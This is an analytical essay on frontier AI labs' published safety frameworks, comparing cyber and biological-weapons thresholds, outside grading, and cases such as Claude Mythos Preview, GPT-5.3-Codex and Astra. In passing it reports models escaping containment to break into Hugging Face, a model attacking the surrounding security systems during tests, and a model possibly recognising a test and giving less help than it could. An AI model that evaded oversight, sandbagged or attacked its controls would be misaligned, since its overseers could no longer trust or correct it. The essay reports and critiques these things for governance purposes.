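A lab has more to lose than anyone else from a finding that its own model is dangerous. That can sway even an honest lab when it decides whether a model's help with weapons is "significant", or whether an odd alert justifies stopping a test. Caution sets the lab back immediately, while much of the harm from a mistake may fall on other people. Labs therefore need outside review even if they know their models best, just as investors want an auditor even though a company knows its own accounts better than any auditor does.

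Labs can try to correct for this internally. OpenAI has a safety committee, drawn from the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, whose duty is to the nonprofit's mission and not to shareholders. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested model delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, acknowledges this but points out that every other member of the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are major OpenAI customers. The group could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. A committee like this can restrain a lab, and apparently has, but most members of the board it is drawn from have divided loyalties.

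### What governments know better

A threshold depends on both what the model can do and what attackers can already do. Anthropic can measure how much people with basic technical backgrounds gain from its model. It is much less able to find out whether groups that want biological weapons have any biology graduates, what they have already tried and what stopped them. Intelligence agencies and the police investigate these questions and keep many of the answers secret. So much knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified that a lab's staff may also be unable to tell whether a model's answer about them is correct.

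A lab can see how people misuse its own products for cyberattacks. Governments can combine reports from many victims with intelligence about hostile states, and they can run the same tests on different companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared models this way on simulated multi-step attacks, and OpenAI cited those comparisons when explaining what the Hugging Face incident meant.

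Potential victims also know things that labs may overlook. Forlini reports that during the attack, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American AI model, but the model's cybersecurity restrictions made it useless, so the company turned to a Chinese one. A lab that drafts its safeguards alone may not consider that defenders could urgently need the capabilities it blocks.

Governments do not acquire this expertise automatically. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a congressional watchdog's finding that the inspectors could generally judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. In two of the largest inspection offices, officials thought it would take up to five more years to review all the plans. Similarly, an AI regulator without technical staff could confirm that a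 lab had run its tests but could not judge whether they were the right ones.

### Control and speed

Labs control training, security and release, so they have to carry out any response, but that gives them no special claim to choose it. Their control is also incomplete. Forlini reports that the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June 2026 over security concerns. Governments can evidently act within weeks, but if they do so without a published standard, outsiders will find their decisions as hard to judge as a silent lab's.

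Labs' own rules can also fall behind. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite committing to review it at least once a year. The framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI was supposed to make before any model reached that level. Although a company can revise its own document faster than a legislature can pass a law, OpenAI had not made the update when Astra reached Critical. OpenAI briefly paused some training and announced that it would revise the framework afterwards.

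### A first draft

Labs' knowledge of their models is a strong reason to make them write the first draft. Without that draft, a regulator might not know which capabilities are emerging, which tests work or which safeguards are practical. The draft should then go to people who can add dangers the lab left out, challenge thresholds that do not fit what is known about attackers, and check the findings. But knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone, whether at a lab or in government, to decide on the public's behalf how much risk it should accept.

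An outside reviewer who saw the alert on 27 June might also have let OpenAI's test continue. But OpenAI would have had to explain its decision, at the time, to someone with no stake in finishing the test, and that person could have asked whether anyone had noticed anything similar before.

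## Which companies have published thresholds, and whether outsiders can check them

Twelve companies had written safety frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared them. Three of the frameworks contained no capability thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), METR also found that nine companies gave conditions for halting a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and nine committed to testing at a set frequency. All twelve described some form of accountability mechanism, including the three without thresholds.

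### Who has published and who has not

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, names the twelve as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It also names six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but published nothing when METR compiled it: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices.

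The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, later assessed nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that five had frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none, almost sixteen months after the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Twelve therefore remains the best count for late 2026, but it is a minimum, because a smaller signatory could have published a framework that neither organisation recorded.

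| Company | Framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

None of the three Chinese companies in the index has a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among METR's Seoul signatories, so they broke no promise made there. Z.ai did sign, and unlike the other two it answered the institute's questionnaire. But it told the institute little about extreme risks beyond saying it was ready to follow government guidance, and a reviewer described that as "complete passivity".

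Meta's and xAI's frameworks have large gaps. The institute's reviewers praised Meta's account of how harm might come about, but complained that the framework left thresholds undisclosed and dealt poorly with chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework contains some thresholds, but the reviewers called them "effectively non-binding" because the company names nobody with the authority to act on them and has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

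### What the grades measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has graded the twelve frameworks in the most detail. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, the supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see the judgement behind it.

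Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores look very low partly because the comparison is with industries that have managed catastrophic risks for decades, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

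An imaginary company that copied every company's best work would still score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that includes thresholds. It would score 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Companies could fix much of their governance by reading one another's documents, but they would find much less good work on thresholds to copy. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

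The Future of Life Institute used a different method. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which was safety frameworks, and gave each company a letter grade for each area they reviewed. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. No company did better than a C+ overall. (OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the index's tables and as a C+ in its text.)

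The two sets of grades do not independently confirm each other, because the institute took its indicators for the area on frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did all the scoring. The grades also only weakly reflect whether a company has published a framework. Alibaba and Z.ai, which have none, earned a D- in that area through credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams, while xAI, which has one, earned only a D.

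Both graders warn that they cannot see what companies do in practice. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present in the text, not whether the company kept it or whether the measure would work. The institute also looked at some conduct, including testing, but it relied mainly on the companies' own publications and answers and had to assume that these were true. It also found it hard to tell whether a company was doing little or just disclosing little. The careful but silent lab imagined earlier would score very badly on both scales. A high score does not guarantee good practice either, since a grader could not have learned from a framework's text how OpenAI's on-call staff would handle the alert of 27 June.

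### Which frameworks have changed since

SaferAI's grades are from 2025, and several of the documents have changed since then. Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and, according to its list of versions, revised it four more times by July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, adding "tracked" levels below the main thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and xAI had also updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute's own grades cover most of these changes, but not Anthropic's July revision.

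OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the leading three. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but no successor appears to have come out by early December.

Outsiders need to know what each revision changed, because a company can improve or weaken a rule without changing its heading. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker with no clear justification. Anthropic is more helpful than most because it posts a marked-up comparison with each of its small revisions. It lists none for the February rewrite, though a comparison would have marked almost all of the text as changed. Anthropic's short notice of that rewrite mentions new safety roadmaps and risk reports but not that the policy had stopped listing cyberattack as a capability to watch.

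### What makes a threshold checkable

A threshold is checkable if two informed outsiders, given the same evidence, would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Labs often base their findings on private tests, so outsiders lack the evidence to check them. Access to the results could solve that problem, but it would not help if outsiders disagreed about what the threshold means.

Anthropic's cutoff score on its virology test is checkable in this sense, but the threshold it feeds into, CB-1, is not, because it depends on the word "significantly". A threshold can also be checkable without being sensible. If a lab promised to act when a model scored 100% on an impossible exam, everyone would correctly agree that no model had crossed the threshold, but the promise would never require the lab to act.

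Most vague thresholds are still clear enough to settle the easy cases. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average in 2024. No informed person would have judged its hacking ability dangerous under any lab's wording. People start to disagree when models can do part of a dangerous task, or can do it in a simulation, as the leading models of 2026 can.

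### Three labs' wording on cyberattack

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all test their models' hacking skills, which makes cyberattack a good subject for comparing their thresholds.

OpenAI has published two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical, the level OpenAI assigned to Astra, if it can, for example, break into many well-defended systems without human help. Both thresholds are capability-based, meaning they depend on what the model can do. An evaluator can therefore test the model against a target without predicting how many criminals will use it.

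Vague adjectives make these thresholds hard to check. Two security experts could watch a model break into the simulated corporate network and disagree about whether the network's defences were "reasonably hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that a model might make human hackers massively more effective before it automated anything, which a threshold centred on automation could miss.

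OpenAI's handling of Astra illustrates the problem with the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached it. It describes the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The framework is stricter, because it refers to critical systems in the real world and to exploits "of all severity levels", and excludes all human intervention. A summary for general readers is bound to lose some detail, and Astra may well satisfy both versions. But some models would satisfy only the summary, so outsiders would need to know which version they were applying.

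A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Harm is closer than skill to what people care about, but it is much harder to check. Two outsiders checking it would have to agree on how often attackers will use the model, how much better it makes them, and how much damage they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that last quantity, because generative AI is now widespread.

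Under a harm-based threshold, the same model could count as dangerous one year and not the next if defenders fixed enough of the world's software in between. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High without reaching Google's threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn its staff when a model is getting close, but the framework does not list their values. Google has so far defined its new tracked levels for weapons of mass destruction and for risks from the model itself, but not for cyberattack.

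Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold at all. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, notes that it said only that such capabilities "require significant investigation". By May 2025 the policy described the worry in more detail, including complex malware and large, hard-to-detect intrusions, but added that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were "not clear at present". The February 2026 rewrite removed the category without settling the question. Anthropic's notices of later revisions do not mention restoring it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons but none for cyberattack. (Anthropic also has a separate framework written to comply with California's law, so this is a gap in the RSP specifically.)

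| Threshold | Type | What two outsiders could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Capability | Which targets are "reasonably hardened" and which flaws matter in practice |
| OpenAI Critical | Capability | How many systems are "many", and how well defended they must be |
| Google cyber uplift level 1 | Harm | How much damage attackers would do with the model and without generative AI |
| Anthropic's RSP | None | Whether a finding of any kind is due |

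None of these passes the test for a model near the threshold. OpenAI's thresholds come closest, because the two outsiders could at least argue about something they had both observed.

### Turning capability into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to put both kinds of threshold on one scale. For each type of attack, they estimate the harm to expect in a year as

*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm that each success does. They calculate this once for a world without AI and once for a world with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Then they sum the differences over all types of attack.

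As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small hospitals, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes ten successes and $20 million in losses a year. A new model then leads more people to try and makes attackers more skilful, raising attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%. There are now 30 successes, which cost $60 million, so AI has added $40 million a year. The extra attempts alone would have added $10 million, and the higher success rate alone $20 million. The remaining $10 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding at the higher rate.

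The lab can also influence the result by choosing who may use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can sign up to use the model over the internet. If vetting customers cut the factor to 0.1, the model in the example would add $4 million in expected harm. If the lab published the weights, the factor could rise above 1. The model can do the same things in all these cases, so it falls on the same side of a capability threshold, even though the expected harm and the case for releasing it are very different.

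Anterola and colleagues apply the method to cybercrime, starting from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion if it were available to everyone. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from the definitions of catastrophic risk in Californian and New York law. To get below $1 billion, a lab would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

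These totals deserve little trust, and their authors largely agree. The $500 billion has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other dollar figure rises and falls with it. The exposure factors are unsourced guesses. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing, fraudulent emails and other everyday crime. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the calculation leaves out that benefit. California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones.

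Even if defenders could cancel all the added everyday crime, about $18 billion would remain, and even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, the total for unrestricted access stays well above $1 billion. It is much less certain whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough, because that depends on exposure factors nobody has measured.

The method's main benefit for checking a threshold like Google's is that it breaks one large disagreement into smaller ones. The two outsiders might find they agree about the success rate and differ only over the number of attempts, which somebody could then study. But the inputs are so uncertain that they could easily go through every step together and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

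### A simpler line for cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they base their proposed minimum threshold for cyberattack on the simulated corporate network rather than the dollar estimates. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps at least once, using up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) in a number of attempts fixed in advance. The token limit is essential because models do better on this test when they can use more tokens, and nobody has yet found the point at which they stop improving.

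Drawing the line between no success and some success avoids having to defend a figure such as 5% or 20% against 4% or 25%. It also matches a real change, because no model in the comparison finished the attack until April 2026. Of the models released that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 in the most recent evaluation.

The proposal has a statistical flaw, though. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so one lucky attempt is still enough. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Whoever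 chooses the number of attempts therefore also sets much of the threshold. Requiring, say, three successes in 30 attempts would avoid the problem.

Even with the flaw, outsiders could check this threshold far more easily than anything in the three labs' frameworks. Two outsiders with the logs would almost certainly agree on whether a model had crossed it. But the test is a simulation, so success is only indirect evidence of what a model could do to a real company. Labs could also train their models for a single public test. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher thresholds for models that can discover flaws on their own and for those that can break into hardened targets, partly because a model may improve at one of these skills and not the other.

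### Why the method gave no line for biological weapons

The three labs' wording is much closer on biological weapons. Google's threshold, which refers to actors with low to medium resources, resembles the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds described earlier. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a common threshold for biological weapons but could not, despite the similar wording.

The main reason is that there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to learn from. *N* is effectively zero, nobody has observed *P* for the whole process, and *h* is the casualty count of an event that has not happened. Experts can guess all three, but no data exist to show whose guesses are any good. With cybercrime, researchers can count break-ins, survey victims and correct estimates that turn out wrong.

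Existing tests are also hard to interpret because an attack has several stages. An attacker has to plan, obtain materials, perhaps modify the agent, prepare it, deliver it and avoid detection. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If there were only two stages, planning with a 50% chance of success and laboratory work with a 1% chance, the overall chance would be 0.5%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 1%, whereas one that raised the laboratory chance to 10% would raise it to 5%. Current tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score near the maximum, and measure preparation and delivery least.

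This is less reassuring than it first appears, because an attacker may have several ways to obtain or deliver materials and needs only one to work. AI tools for designing proteins and automating laboratories are also beginning to help with the physical stages. The evidence on how much today's models help overall is mixed. A controlled study by RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans people made with earlier models and those made with the internet alone. Later work reported that models could guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA they could buy.

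Uplift studies come closest to providing the evidence a threshold needs. In Anthropic's studies, participants produced protocols that scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the mark of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. The newer model may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could. No other company has run the same trial, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

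Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the threshold they would set if the evidence existed. A model would cross it if experts' stage-by-stage estimates showed that the model roughly doubled the overall chance of success, with the improvement concentrated in the physical stages. This is more useful than an invented number because it gives researchers something specific to measure. Until someone measures it, though, the three frameworks agree only in their wording.

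The wording of a published threshold may not settle whether a model has crossed it, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that if it took the threshold "at face value", that model and "many models already" gave significant help. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and it revised the wording in May. Anthropic was open about the problem and probably right about the risk, but outsiders who had only read the policy would have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

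### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks with no human guidance for less than $50 a run. Anthropic instead gave access through Project Glasswing to a group of organisations that secure the most critical software (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

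The RSP did not require this, because it no longer had a cyber threshold. Anthropic had dropped the category exactly six weeks earlier. The version in force on the day was five days old, and one of its few changes clarified that Anthropic could still take precautions the policy did not require, as it then did.

Outsiders could judge quite a lot about Mythos Preview itself. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. In the institute's April report, the model completed an attack on the simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later evaluation it did so in 6 of 10. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had completed none. Another outside analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks but found its advantage in discovering flaws less clear. Outsiders could also apply a competitor's threshold,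 and Anterola and colleagues conclude that the model met OpenAI's definition of High.

Outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic had followed its own rule on cyberattack, because it had none. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone instead of only to chosen organisations, nobody could have shown that it had broken the RSP on cyberattack. Anyone who suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to impress customers had no published threshold to test that suspicion against. Outsiders also could not tell what would have to change before the company lifted the restriction, or whether it had chosen too many organisations or too few.

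OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. It classified the model as High, added safeguards, opened a programme for trusted users and published its results. Anterola and colleagues present this as a threshold working as intended, with a condition set in advance, a result that clearly crossed it, and documented consequences. This overstates how clear the result was, because the framework sets no pass mark for the simulated network and the model completed it in two of ten attempts. But outsiders could compare what OpenAI did with what it had written.

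Anthropic had no cyber threshold, yet it restricted its model more tightly than the other company did. Grading the two companies' texts on cyberattack would have put Anthropic second. Anthropic deserves credit for the decision, and the voluntary restriction probably did more good than a well-worded rule that a lab ignored. But relying on voluntary restrictions means relying on the company to make a good decision again next time, with more money at stake.

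Since October 2026, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of wider access. Outsiders can therefore see who can get the capability, but not how dangerous a model has to be before the company restricts it. At the end of November, the company announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Even with every test result, outsiders could not tell in January whether Anthropic had met that condition, because it depends on the company's satisfaction and not on anything the model can do.

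## Whether a stated response binds the lab that wrote it

Amodei said that Anthropic might extend its delay, so whatever the company does in January will be consistent with his statement. Safety frameworks contain many sentences like this, mixed in with others that a lab could clearly break. Readers who take all of these sentences as promises will think the lab has committed to much more than it has.

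### Commitments, expectations and discretion

One way to tell these sentences apart is to ask what the lab would have to do to break each one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains all the main kinds. OpenAI writes that systems at its High threshold "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. This is a commitment, because releasing such a system without safeguards would break it. For its higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI writes that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". This is a statement of intent. Astra reached Critical before any update, contrary to OpenAI's expectation, but the company could fairly say that it had not promised to update the framework first.

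OpenAI also reserves some decisions for itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that oversees the framework, "retains discretion over when to request deep dive evaluations", which are slower tests that can involve outside experts or laboratory work. This provision imposes no duty on the group, so the group cannot violate it.

The verb in a sentence doesn't reliably show whether the sentence binds the lab. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", which sounds firm but sets no deadline, so there is no date by which the company would have broken it. A commitment can also impose a firm duty but leave unclear what the duty involves. The "must" for High models is firm, but OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficiently". Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

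### Three clauses that loosen a promise

Labs can usually change the text of even a clear commitment whenever they like. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, includes the line "we will update this FGF as our processes and regulatory requirements change". In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", which obliges it to announce changes but does not limit them.

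OpenAI (2026) describes the older document, the Preparedness Framework, as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", while the newer document applies the relevant parts of it. OpenAI may therefore have no legal duty to keep a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These are real restrictions, and the public acknowledgment is especially useful to outsiders. But if a rival's safeguards stopped 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 99%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. If every lab had this clause,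 each could judge that lowering its own safeguards made little difference, and the others could all end up only slightly more protective than the most careless lab.

Competitors can also affect a lab's ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that rivals' models already pose. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this publicly. A rival's release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause that would oblige it to tell the public. Anthropic has gone further since February 2026 by making its plans to delay development depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

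### GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model to reach the High threshold for cyberattack. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so this amounted to accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

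These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, which acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its testers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that a model rated High for cyber capability needs them only if it can also work for long periods without human direction, which OpenAI calls long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

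The dispute is about how to read two columns of a table in the framework. One describes the risk, including that a High model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The other lists what the company has to do, and it requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. If the requirements column governs, he is right. OpenAI's best support is in another part of the framework, which lists a misalignment report for High models as a potential response to long-range autonomy. That suggests the company had the combination in mind.

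However, OpenAI also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments that can show a model is safe from misalignment. It could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and argued in a safeguards report that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to cause severe harm. Such a report should include evidence and an assessment of the remaining risk, but OpenAI did not have to produce one if the requirement never applied. The difference matters because OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

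The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, though that does not establish that OpenAI broke the law or that the model was dangerous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for reading safety frameworks the same way. Otherwise, labs benefit from unclear drafting and can choose an interpretation after seeing what the model can do. OpenAI published its clarification with the model, too late for anyone to object before the release. Nolan reports that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders could not see whether OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale, which is the condition in the text.

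### Astra

Six months later, OpenAI faced a much stricter rule. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the company's response to Astra might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical | Tightened security and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent from 7 August | Very little, because this happened inside the company |
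| A halt to further development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard | Paused work that did not meet new controls and continued some other work | Only the dates and descriptions that OpenAI gave |
| An updated framework before any model reached Critical (an expectation) | Released Astra under the old framework | That no update had appeared |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Judged that it had them, and restricted advanced cyber work to a few testers | How the released product behaves, but not what counts as sufficient |

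The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But on 7 August OpenAI announced a pause only in "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet these strengthened security control requirements". Some training and testing of Astra met the requirements and continued. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, stayed on hold until 28 August.

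Whether OpenAI complied depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If OpenAI had to write the standard into the framework, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it published a new version, which it had not done by early December. If describing the new controls in a blog post was enough, OpenAI met the condition the same day it announced its doubts, and the strictest response in the framework could end as soon as it began.

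Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, wrote that the steps followed OpenAI's rules. This reading is defensible, but few people who read "halt further development" would expect development to continue under tighter security.

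Another defence is that on 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical but had not yet confirmed it. OpenAI deserves credit for acting more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding. But it announced the confirmation on 1 September in the same post that declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it had restarted the large training run four days earlier. If a lab controls when it confirms a finding, it can wait until its response is ready, and the rule then never causes a delay.

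It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI says it paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. The company might have done the same without a Preparedness Framework.

The evidence for the finding was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The people who maintain V8 can confirm the two new flaws once OpenAI discloses them, so this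 part of the finding does not depend entirely on OpenAI's own account.

The case for release was harder to check. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including classifiers, may catch much of the remaining 8.5%. But the framework has OpenAI choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and the 1 September post does not give the threshold for this result. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The large difference is encouraging, although a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

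On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Its post of 1 September reported no results from these groups and left the details of OpenAI's own safety testing to the system card, which came out with the model two days later. Outsiders therefore had almost no time to challenge the decision before the release. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the release because, according to Fortune (2026), it sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream.

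### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company still plans to delay development, broadly if it is leading the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

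Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors continued. The company also argued that, without government help, a single firm probably could not achieve the strongest security Anthropic had once planned to require, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

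Critics saw the company abandoning its promise just as it was becoming difficult to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, sympathised with parts of the change but worried about losing clear lines, since danger could then grow gradually without any single moment that caused alarm. The condition about leading the field is also hard to check, because labs do not know exactly how capable their rivals' unreleased models are, and the public knows even less.

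In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It would grade its progress publicly but did not treat the goals as hard commitments. The reports have already proved useful, since Anthropic disclosed the eleven months of unscreened contractor conversations in one of them. Outsiders now learn more about what went wrong, but because the rewrite weakened the stated response, they have less basis for insisting that Anthropic stop.

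The four revisions between February and July made much smaller changes, such as rewording the threshold for novel weapons. In November, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for.

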